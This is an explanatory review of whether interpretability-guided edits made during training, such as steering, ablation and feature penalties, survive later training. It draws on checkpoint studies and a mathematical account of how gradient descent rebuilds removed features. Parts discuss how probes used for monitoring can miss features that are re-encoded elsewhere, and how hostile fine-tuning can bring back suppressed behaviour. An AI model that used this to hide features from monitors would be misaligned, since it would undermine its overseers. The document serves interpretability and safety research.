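# Does the timing of interpretability-guided interventions during training determine whether they stick?

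## What it means for a change made during training to stick

An interpretability-guided intervention changes a neural network by acting on its internal representations instead of its inputs or training examples. Researchers locate the internal activity that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, and then strengthen, weaken or remove it. They mostly do this to finished networks, but sometimes they do it during training, in the hope that the finished network will keep the change without further intervention. Later training can undo the change, and how much it undoes may depend on when researchers intervened.

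A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. Training repeats one step many times. The network processes a batch of examples, a loss function scores how wrong the outputs were, and an algorithm works out the gradient: for each weight, how the loss would move if that weight rose slightly. Every weight then shifts a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate (the step size), the update is

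θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that training does not distinguish between two internal features that lower the loss equally well. If every waterbird in the training photographs sits on water, a classifier that relies on the water does as well as one that relies on the bird. This is a good reason to intervene, but also a reason to doubt that an intervention will last, because later updates will tend to reverse an edit that raises the loss.

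### Features and directions

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a vector h with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input or output that the network represents in its activations, for instance that a request is harmful. Most researchers assume that many features each correspond to a direction v, and that the dot product h·v roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a useful approximation rather than a law. Some features lie on curved surfaces, and finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that it is the only one.

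The least compute-intensive way to find a direction is to collect activations with and without the property and subtract one average from the other. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the property from labelled activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), and its fitted weights W give the direction. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few entries z from a large dictionary of directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Researchers then name each entry after the inputs that activate it.

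A probe can read a feature accurately even if the network does not use it, and the best direction for reading a feature is not always the best one for changing behaviour. When Fel and colleagues trained a bird classifier to ignore backgrounds, using a difference of averages as the direction gave about 90% accuracy on the group of images the classifier handled worst, while using the direction from a probe fitted on the same images gave about 80%.

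Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever lies along it, with v scaled to length one:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary and steering as evidence that it is sufficient. It limits both conclusions to the conditions tested, because another feature may compensate. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant persona in language models, ablating a single autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour already known to go with it. Other features can carry the same information, or the network can derive it again from another word in the text.

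### Changing activations versus changing weights

Neither formula changes the weights when applied to a finished network, so turning the steering off restores the original network. For this reason, *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies steering as easy to reverse and fine-tuning as hard to reverse. The question of whether a change sticks hardly arises when steering is applied after training.

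Whether a change sticks becomes a question when the same edit to the activations is applied during training, because the gradient then flows through the altered activations and the weights adapt to them. If the edit ablates a feature's direction v, the layer above receives activations with no component along v, so it cannot learn to read the feature there, and the layers below get no gradient through that point to write it. But if the layer above already read v before the ablation began, plain gradient descent leaves those connections unchanged, and part of the old behaviour can return immediately when the ablation is lifted.

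To keep a network from acquiring a bad trait, researchers can steer it *towards* the trait during fine-tuning, then remove the steering afterwards. Because the steering already supplies what the data would have taught, less of the trait ends up in the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining an unwanted concept away from the learning signal, and Barez and colleagues report that such preventative steering limits how much of a trait a model picks up. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports a related result, that when training reliably supplies a feature at a fixed location, gradient descent gradually erodes the network's own duplicate encodings of it.

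A third method adds a penalty to the loss instead of editing the activations directly. The network then minimises L = R + λω, where R is the ordinary task loss and ω measures how much the network expresses or relies on the feature. With all three methods, a change sticks if the difference in behaviour remains after the intervention has ended and training has continued.

### What "early" refers to

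Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, by far the longest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of general text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Some developers add stages in between. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fully open model family of the same name, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of "midtraining" on selected data and, for the smaller model, another 50 billion of long documents, all before post-training.

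On those figures, midtraining begins after about 97% of the base model's tokens. An intervention at its first step is therefore early in the stage but very late in the run, and one at the first step of fine-tuning is later still. Experiments differ in whether they measure timing within a stage or across the run. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests interventions that start after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token pretraining run, whereas most work on steering during training takes place entirely within fine-tuning. A finding that earlier is better by one measure may not hold by the other.

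### Four tests of sticking

A claim that a change stuck is incomplete unless we name the training it survived, because a change can fade under one kind of training and largely survive another. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) shows this for documents, though not for features. The researchers re-ran the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, with several thousand extra documents inserted, and compared the result with the developer's original run. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of roughly 24,000 updates had lost about four fifths of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Yet 89% of the average effect remained after the whole post-training recipe was applied.

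The most natural test of whether a change sticks is to remove the intervention and continue training on the same data. This test can be severe because the data still includes the examples that taught the old behaviour.

Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data that isn't intended to affect the change. Sam and colleagues train their models for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then measure how often the models comply with harmful requests. Developers care about this test because customers routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

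Researchers can also use fine-tuning to try to reverse the change, by training the network on the removed behaviour and measuring how much data it needs to relearn it. To interpret the result, they need to compare it with a network that never had the behaviour. If the edited network relearns much faster, the edit probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it. Barez and colleagues report a similar contrast: the capability is hard to bring out, even with hostile fine-tuning, in models whose pretraining data never included certain hazardous material, while models that had it "unlearned" afterwards may still hold the knowledge.

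The fourth test looks inside the network for re-encoding, in which it relearns a removed feature in another part of its representation (the mathematics of training gives reasons to expect this). Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring:

- reuse the original probe;
- refit a linear probe at the same layer;
- refit a nonlinear one there;
- look in another layer;
- hand the inputs or outputs to a different model.

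The last level does not show what the edited network contains, and the others can disagree sharply. In one experiment, the group applied LEACE, which erases what linear probes can read, at a middle layer of the vision network DINOv2 while it trained on bird photographs. The original probe then scored 0.44 at reading the background, and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nonlinear probes scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

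However, a readable feature is a warning rather than proof that the change failed, because a model needs some internal sense of harmfulness to refuse harmful requests. The important question is whether the old behaviour returns, and a hidden copy of the feature suggests a way it could.

### Three hypotheses about timing

The *foundation* hypothesis holds that early changes last because later learning builds on them. Some support comes from forked runs, in which researchers restart training from one saved checkpoint several times with different random noise. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that forks from an early checkpoint may settle in separate regions of weight space, with a ridge of higher loss between them, while forks from a later checkpoint tend to end up in the same region. Small differences can therefore have more effect on where a run ends up if they occur early. Work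 on critical periods, where poor data early in training leaves permanent deficits, also supports the hypothesis. But the survey also reports that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, and that some early mechanisms turn into others or vanish, so not everything learned early serves as a foundation.

According to the *recency* hypothesis, late changes last because little training remains to undo them. The results for the OLMo documents fit this hypothesis. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept 21% of their peak effect to the end of the stage, compared with 82% for those inserted after update 20,000.

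On the *data* hypothesis, the timing of an intervention matters less than whether the remaining training data still reward the old behaviour. Fel and colleagues find that the speed of re-encoding depends on the learning rate and on how much the intervention raises task loss, and that in their linear model re-encoding vanishes once the network has converged. An edit that doesn't raise task loss should then tend to stick whenever it is made. Timing would still appear to matter because the data change from stage to stage. General web text, for example, may contain many instances of a behaviour that never appears in a fine-tuning set.

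These can all be partly true. Sam and colleagues described two intuitions before running any experiments: a late intervention may be superficial and easy to remove, and an early one may hold the model back before it has learned basic language.

### Why onset is hard to isolate

Changing an intervention's onset, the moment it starts, also changes almost everything else that could affect whether it lasts. In a run of 100 steps, for example, the learning rate might, ignoring a brief warm-up, stay at 1 until step 80 and then fall linearly to 0.1. The baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026), a project on language-model architectures, use a similar schedule with a curved decay over the final 20% of updates. The sum of the learning rate over a stretch of steps roughly indicates how far the weights can move during it.

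| Run | Ablation active | Steps active | Summed learning rate while active | Steps left afterwards | Summed learning rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11–100 | 90 | 80.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 81–100 | 20 | 10.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 11–20 | 10 | 10.0 | 80 | 70.6 |
| D | 81–90 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 3.0 |

The ablations in runs A and B start at different times and end together, so the earlier one lasts four and a half times as long. Neither run includes any training after the ablation, so neither tests whether the change sticks unless more training is added. Real experiments are set up this way too. In the pretraining runs of Sam and colleagues, starting the intervention at 0%, 20% or 60% of training means 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of training under it.

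Runs C and D both intervene for ten steps. Their dose, the total amount of intervened training, is also equal when measured in steps, though it could differ if the ablation were active only on alternate steps. But run C has eight times as many steps after the intervention as run D, and about 23 times as much summed learning rate over those steps. If D's change survives and C's does not, the reason may be this difference in later training rather than the stage of development at which each intervention began. In a run of fixed length, the steps before, during and after the intervention add up to a fixed total, so changing the onset must also change the duration, the number of later steps, or both.

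In the OLMo experiment, late documents were both recent and seen at a low learning rate, which shrank their peak effect from 0.0843 to 0.0217 (in log-likelihood per token). Multiplying each peak by the share that survived gives about 0.018 in both cases, so judged by the final checkpoint alone, timing made almost no difference. Banaei and colleagues found the two opposing trends, smaller peaks but better retention for later documents, only because they had scored checkpoints throughout training. They warn that the near-cancellation is specific to that learning-rate schedule.

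A feature direction found at one checkpoint may fit another badly, and early in training the feature may not exist yet. An edit that uses the same formula and the same direction v can be precise at step 80 and little more than noise at step 10.

A better design borrows from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which takes checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate part of a run and applies the same learning-rate decay to each. A timing experiment could fork the imaginary run at steps 20 and 70, find the direction again in each fork, ablate it for ten steps, and then give both forks the same further training and decay. Each fork would need a control trained the same way but without the ablation. The forks would then match in duration, dose, learning rate and remaining training, but differ in how much training came before the ablation.

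In that design, the foundation hypothesis predicts that the change lasts better in the fork from step 20. The recency hypothesis predicts a difference only if one fork gets less training after the change, and the data hypothesis predicts one only if the forks are trained on different data after the change.

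## Checkpoint studies of when features and circuits form

Researchers can only steer or ablate a feature that the network already has, so how early they can intervene depends on when the feature forms during training.

Checkpoint studies determine when features appear by applying the same measurement to copies of a network saved at different points in training. Many use Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints each, from random weights to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, less than 1% of the run.

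### Induction heads

An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, in proportion to the attention it gives each. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head attends to the token that came after "Mrs" last time and raises the probability of "Dursley". The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token before it. The induction head uses those records to find positions that follow a "Mrs".

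*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 language models through training and found that induction heads form abruptly. The researchers measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which also shows a visible bump in the loss curve. Models with a single layer, which cannot chain two heads, never formed induction heads or gained much from context.

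For the larger models, the evidence was mostly that the changes happened at the same time, and the researchers called their case circumstantial. They also had some evidence from an intervention. When they changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without help from another layer, the gain from context came earlier, and one-layer models acquired it too. When a circuit forms therefore depends on the architecture as well as the amount of data.

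In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for the same heads in three newer models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token. Xu tested eight to ten checkpoints per model on random tokens containing a repeated pair, and classified a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a uniform baseline. Xu also counted attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text, regardless of what that token is.

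| Model | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are attention sinks | Overlap between first and final induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | 300 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 419 billion | 0.29 |

These dates are upper limits. Xu's previous Pythia checkpoint was at about 1 billion tokens, so the heads could easily have formed in the window that Olsson and colleagues reported. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens. Even so, induction heads appear within about the first 2% of training in every model, and sinks take over much later.

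The last column matters more for interventions. It shows that only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set are in both. In OLMo the sets differ because some heads join late, but in the other two models strong early heads also drop out. OLMoE's two most selective induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

Xu then tested whether the heads that dropped out still mattered. Zeroing the Pythia group lowered accuracy on the synthetic task by 10.2 percentage points when the heads first formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training, when the heads had become attention sinks. Zeroing the OLMoE group reduced accuracy by 10.3 points at first and by 4.0 points at the end, which was most of the 4–5% that these models then scored on the task. The two strongest OLMoE heads had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current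 token, a step that induction relies on.

Xu had only one training run per model, so which heads drop out is probably a matter of chance. But an edit aimed at particular heads can clearly remain after those heads would have dropped out. Disabling Pythia's early induction heads at 6 billion tokens would partly affect heads that drop out in normal training anyway.

### Following features through pretraining

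Researchers can track an attention head across checkpoints because its position in the network is fixed. Features are harder to track because they are numbered differently in sparse autoencoders fitted separately to two checkpoints. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also reports that even autoencoders with the same training data can learn different features. So when a feature seems to appear or disappear between checkpoints, the change is sometimes an artefact of the measurement.

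A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Each feature has a single activation for a given input but a separate vector at each checkpoint, and the length of that vector indicates how strongly the feature is present there. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks how models turn activations into predicted tokens, uses a crosscoder because matching separate dictionaries is error-prone.

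Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features were present in the random initial weights and slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models were mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Feature directions from before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those from after it. The later directions rotated slowly enough that the final ones still resembled those from just after step 1,000. In rare cases, the crosscoder split one very active feature into several similar ones.

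Most features then lasted for over 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Because 11 of those checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that forms at that step can be present in at most 21 of them, or 66%, so most features survived almost to the end.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used the riskier method of training separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M, and matched features by the inputs that activate them. They also found a turning point near step 1,000. The rate at which new features appeared fell about fortyfold over those first steps. Roughly 50 features in each model persisted through most of training, and 73% of these in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one had appeared by step 1,000.

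By step 1,000, these lasting features responded to largely the same things as they would at the end of training, but their directions were still close to random relative to the final ones. When the researchers put the step-1,000 directions into the final autoencoder for the 160M model, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). So a researcher could identify a lasting feature at step 1,000 and still have a direction that is useless later. However, nearly all of this increase in loss came from features for stray bytes and broken characters. Removing only the features with a clear meaning raised the loss by about 0.001 nats, so the result may not carry over to a concept like harmfulness.

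A model's behaviour is a poor guide to when its features and circuits form. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested whether Pythia 1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then levelled off. But the features behind it kept changing up to 286 billion tokens, as detectors for grammatical classes, such as prepositions, replaced detectors for particular word fragments. In BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, features for single languages merged into shared ones. Features can also form before the behaviour changes. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), probes could detect some features while the loss was barely moving, and many of those features disappeared after the loss fell.

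Different measurement methods can also give different formation times for what looks like the same thing. Ge and colleagues found that induction features in Pythia 6.9B mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000, whereas Xu found induction heads in Pythia 1B by step 3,000. The models differ in size, and a feature in a middle layer differs from a head's attention pattern. Still, anyone who wants to intervene "when induction forms" has to choose between points in training that are far apart.

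### Persona and refusal directions

Most of these features concern grammar and word fragments. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied traits more relevant to safety in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, which they computed as the difference between a model's average activations when it writes with the trait and when it writes with the opposite trait. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

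The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text in character. The evil trait reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining ones, yet they could still steer the fully post-trained model. This is less puzzling than it looks, but it doesn't mean that an old direction would do for ablation. Suppose the feature now lies along w, the old direction is v, both have length one, and w·v = 0.3. Steering with αv adds 0.3α along w, and a larger α can make up the shortfall. But ablating v from an activation sw leaves

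(sw − 0.3sv)·w = (1 − 0.3²)s = 0.91s

so 91% of the feature's strength remains, and there is no α to turn up. An ablation that runs for long during early training therefore needs a fresh direction from time to time.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, finds that models refuse almost nothing before instruction tuning and acquire most of their safety behaviour during it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, reports no working refusal direction in the base version of OLMo 2 1B but finds one after supervised fine-tuning. Some base models do refuse occasionally, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes a refusal direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, although that direction generally fails to steer the fine-tuned versions.

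On this evidence, a developer could target a sycophancy direction during almost all of pretraining, but would usually have to wait until post-training to target refusal. Adding safety data to pretraining, as Sam and colleagues do, might let the developer target refusal earlier.

### When the same edit helps early and hurts late

A component may do different jobs at different checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how models complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears once. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one, so a negative value means the model scores John higher.

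Early in training, Pythia models scored below chance (50%) on this task. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 for the 160M and 410M models and at step 1,000 for the 1B model. The 160M model fell to 31.7%, even though its general language-modelling loss was falling steadily. Accuracy also dropped below chance in all nine additional 160M runs, which used different random seeds, data orders or initial weights.

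At each of two checkpoints, the researchers replaced the 160M model's activations at the second "John" with activations from a sentence with a different name there. At the low point, this raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33. Random vectors of matching length had almost identical effects, so the effect came from destroying the information at that position rather than from importing another name. At the other three positions they tested, the effect did not change sign between checkpoints.

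They found similar reversals in larger Pythia models and in other families, although they did not use the same intervention everywhere:

| Model | What the researchers replaced | Change in logit difference, early | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | activations at the second "John" | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Pythia 2.8B | the second "John" in the prompt itself | +0.46 | −4.08 |
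| Pythia 6.9B | activations at the second "John" | +0.84 | −4.12 |
| Pythia 12B | activations at the second "John" | +0.43 | −3.96 |
| GPT-2, two runs | output of the first feed-forward block | +1.12 and +1.47 | −4.08 and −4.61 |
| OLMo 1B | activations at the second "John" | +0.04 | −5.14 |

The early gain in OLMo is tiny, though its confidence interval excludes zero. The reversal also appears in a different task, where a model given "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 23. In the three smaller Pythia models, replacing the activations at the "23" raised the task score by 0.08 to 0.32 at step 1,000 but lowered it by 0.67 to 0.74 at the end of training.

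For the naming task, Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two computations that develop at different times. Some attention heads copy the repeated name into the prediction. Replacing their outputs at the low point with an average from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the 160M, 410M and 1B models. Changing the name that these heads read at its first mention shifted their contribution to the new name, which is good evidence that they copy names.

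Another head later suppresses the repeated name. In the 160M model, it gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later, and 93% at the end. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early checkpoint closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Suppression therefore accounts for a large part, but not all, of the recovery.

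At step 2,000, ablating the information at the second "John" immediately improves the 160M model's performance, which is a good reason to intervene, but the improvement might not last. The suppressing head attends to that position, and without useful information there, gradient descent might never form the head, which could leave the final model worse off. Or the head might form a few thousand steps late, once the ablation ends, and the intervention would have no lasting effect.

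Checkpoints from an undisturbed run cannot distinguish between these outcomes. They show when a circuit normally forms, but not what would happen if something blocked it at that step. The same limit applies to the features that Stecher and colleagues found to be settled by step 1,000. They liken the early phase to a critical period but call their evidence correlational.

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once the model has a copied name to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. They write that researchers would have to change the data or intervene during training to find out, as others have done by clamping induction circuits while a network learns.

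## Mathematical analysis of why training rebuilds a removed feature

A network with two linear layers is simple enough that Fel and colleagues can calculate what training does after someone removes a feature. As long as the feature still helps with the task, gradient descent begins to rebuild it at the next update.

### The two-layer model

The network receives core features x_c, which it is supposed to use, and one unwanted feature x_u. In a network that screens résumés, x_c might describe the applicant's experience and x_u the applicant's gender. An encoder W turns the whole input x into hidden activations z. A projection P removes the part of z that encodes x_u, and a linear head w turns the rest, h, into a prediction ŷ:

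z = Wx

h = Pz

ŷ = wᵀh

The projection is P = I − AAᵀ, where the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions to remove. With a single direction, this is the ablation formula given earlier. The researchers apply a fixed P from time t = 0 onward while all the weights keep training. In this linear setting, a very strong penalty on the feature has the same effect on training as the projection.

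Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)², it is simply the error, ŷ − y. Let β_c and β_u be the coefficients that the best possible linear predictor puts on the core and unwanted features, and let E stand for an average over the data. The analysis makes these assumptions:

- Training is plain gradient descent on the average loss over all the data, in steps so small that the weights follow a smooth path.
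- Every input has a variance of one, and the core features are uncorrelated with one another.
- By t = 0 the network has reached the lowest loss that any linear predictor can reach, so E(δx) = 0, and it uses x_u to do so (β_u ≠ 0).
- At t = 0 the columns of W have length one and are perpendicular, so each input has a hidden direction of its own.

The last assumption, that the removed feature and the core features have separate hidden directions, is the least natural. A two-layer linear network that starts from small weights and predicts a single number ends up representing all its features along one hidden direction, so removing that direction would remove the core features too. Fel and colleagues treat the separate directions as a stand-in for a representation that pretraining has already shaped.

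### The gradient under projection

Because P is symmetric, the prediction can also be written as ŷ = (Pw)ᵀWx. A small change to W therefore affects the prediction in proportion to Pw and x, and a small change to w affects it in proportion to PWx. Multiplying by δ, averaging over the data and moving downhill gives Proposition 1:

dw/dt = −PW E(δx)

dW/dt = −(Pw) E(δx)ᵀ

Both updates lie entirely in the space that P keeps. Since AᵀP = 0, neither has any component along the removed directions, so the weights that wrote x_u there keep their values, as do the head weights that read it. The old encoding is frozen, but it is still in the network. (It would not stay exactly frozen under weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Nor would it generally do so under an optimiser like Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately.)

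The new encoding appears in W_u, the column of W that acts on x_u:

dW_u/dt = −(Pw) E(δx_u)

After the ablation, neither factor on the right is small. Pw, the part of the head that survives the projection, has to be sizeable because the network reads the core features through it. The ablation removes the term β_u x_u from the prediction, which changes E(δx_u) from zero to −β_u if the ablation is exact, the loss is squared error and x_u is independent of the core features. The new encoding then starts growing at a rate of ‖Pw‖β_u. Its effect on the prediction grows at ‖Pw‖²β_u, because the head reads the new encoding through Pw as well.

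W_u does not appear on the right-hand side, so training can start rebuilding the feature even when no trace of it remains. If the ablation misses part of x_u, recovery starts from a higher level but at nearly the same speed. With the logistic loss (common for yes-or-no targets) and Gaussian inputs, the rate is at most a quarter as high, but growth still begins immediately.

### A worked example

In an example with one core feature x_c that is independent of x_u, the target is y = x_c + x_u. Hidden unit 1 copies x_c, hidden unit 2 copies x_u, and the head adds them with weights of one, so the loss is zero. Ablating unit 2 changes the prediction to x_c and the error to −x_u, which raises the loss to 0.5.

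Call the surviving unit's weights a (on x_c) and b (on x_u), and its head weight c. The network now predicts c(ax_c + bx_u), and with a learning rate η, Proposition 1 gives these updates:

a ← a − ηc(ca − 1)

b ← b − ηc(cb − 1)

c ← c − η[a(ca − 1) + b(cb − 1)]

At the start, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The coefficient on x_c is already correct, so only b has a gradient. With η = 0.1 the first few updates are:

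| Updates | a | b | c | Coefficient on x_c (ca) | Coefficient on x_u (cb) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.190 | 1.009 | 1.009 | 0.192 | 0.327 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.272 | 1.023 | 1.023 | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.345 | 1.041 | 1.037 | 0.360 | 0.206 |

If training continues, a and b both approach 0.84, c approaches 1.19, and the loss returns to zero. The unit that used to carry only x_c now carries both inputs equally. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes something similar in language models fine-tuned to recognise names, where neurons carried a mixture of old and relearned concepts after pruning and retraining.

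The coefficient on x_u passes 0.5 at the sixth update, much sooner than if the network were learning the same relation from scratch. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that when both layers start with small weights, the coefficient barely moves at first and then rises along an S-shaped curve. From a starting coefficient of 0.001, the paper's formula gives about 35 updates to reach 0.5. The rebuild skips this slow start because the head's weights are already large. After an ablation early in training, while those weights are still small, the feature might therefore return more slowly, although the network would be learning everything else slowly too.

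Fel and colleagues never lift the projection, but the example shows what would happen if they did. Unit 2 still copies x_u with a head weight of one, so if the ablation ends after the fourth update, the total coefficient on x_u is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. The network then relies on the unwanted feature more than it did before the intervention, until further training on the same data brings the coefficient back to one.

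In this model, the timing of the ablation doesn't affect the final reliance on the feature, because only one pair of coefficients minimises the loss and training eventually reaches it. This result matches the data hypothesis, but it isn't strong evidence against the foundation hypothesis. A deep nonlinear network can have many solutions with equally low loss, and an early intervention might affect which one it reaches.

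### Residual networks

Most language models are residual networks, in which each block reads a shared stream of activations and adds its output to it. If r is the stream and f the block's computation, with weights θ, then

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(rᵢ₋₁; θᵢ)

Suppose the researchers project the stream after block j, and let F stand for everything above that point, so that ŷ = F(Prⱼ). Proposition 2 gives the update for every block i up to and including j:

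dθᵢ/dt = −E[δ (∂fᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ (∂rⱼ/∂rᵢ)ᵀ P∇F]

P∇F measures how the prediction responds to changes in the part of the stream that the projection keeps, so it plays the same role as Pw. The factor before it, (∂rⱼ/∂rᵢ)ᵀ, carries this gradient back through the blocks in between. In a residual network this factor includes the identity matrix, because the stream passes straight through each block. The gradient therefore directly pushes every block below the projection to write x_u in directions that later layers already read. In the group's experiment on sycophancy, most of the weight changes were indeed in the few blocks just below the layer with the penalty.

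The freezing result is weaker here. If the last block before the projection ends in a linear map, that map's weights along the removed directions stay fixed, but earlier blocks can still change what they write there. Blocks after the projection can write into the removed directions again, and attention can copy x_u from another token. To keep the directions clear, researchers would have to project the stream at every later layer as well. The proposition also assumes that each block adds its output directly to the stream, so it doesn't cover post-norm architectures, which normalise the stream after each addition.

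### Fast and slow recovery

In the worked example, the core feature could not make up for the loss of x_u because the two were independent. Unwanted features are often correlated with wanted ones, and then the network can recover its accuracy in two ways. Fel and colleagues model this by writing

x_u = ρ(d·x_c) + √(1 − ρ²) ε

where d is a direction of length one among the core features, ε is independent noise with a variance of one, and ρ is the correlation between x_u and d·x_c. The core features explain a share ρ² of the variance of x_u. The rest of the argument uses the squared loss and an exact ablation.

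Let k = WᵀPw be the network's current coefficients on its inputs, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Proposition 1 then implies

dk/dt = −MΣ(k − β), with M = ‖Pw‖²I + (PW)ᵀ(PW)

Right after the ablation, the coefficient on x_u grows at rate ‖Pw‖²β_u, as before. But the coefficient on d·x_c now grows too, at rate (‖Pw‖² + 1)ρβ_u, so the core features start to substitute for the missing one.

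M changes as the weights change, which rules out an explicit solution. The researchers therefore replace it with a constant, μI, which is exact if the head does not train. They consider this close to the worst case for their argument, since the real M initially gives core features an advantage. With that simplification, the share of the original reliance on x_u that has returned by time t is

1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t))

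and the extra weight on d·x_c is

½β_u(e^(−μ(1−ρ)t) − e^(−μ(1+ρ)t))

The first exponential in the formula for reliance decays quickly and the second slowly. Just after the ablation, the network gives x_u too little weight. This error is the sum of two equal parts. In the first, both x_u and d·x_c get too little weight. In the second, x_u gets too little and d·x_c gets too much. If the two features usually rise and fall together, the first part causes large prediction errors, so gradient descent corrects it quickly. The effects of the second part mostly cancel out, so it produces little gradient and is corrected slowly. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show more generally that gradient descent starting from zero has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of a direction with variance s by time t, so low-variance directions are fitted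 last.

The extra weight on d·x_c therefore rises during the fast phase and drains away during the slow one, as the network shifts back to x_u. It peaks at

t_stop = (1/2μρ) ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

which Fel and colleagues propose as a stopping point. Their formulas give the following results at that time:

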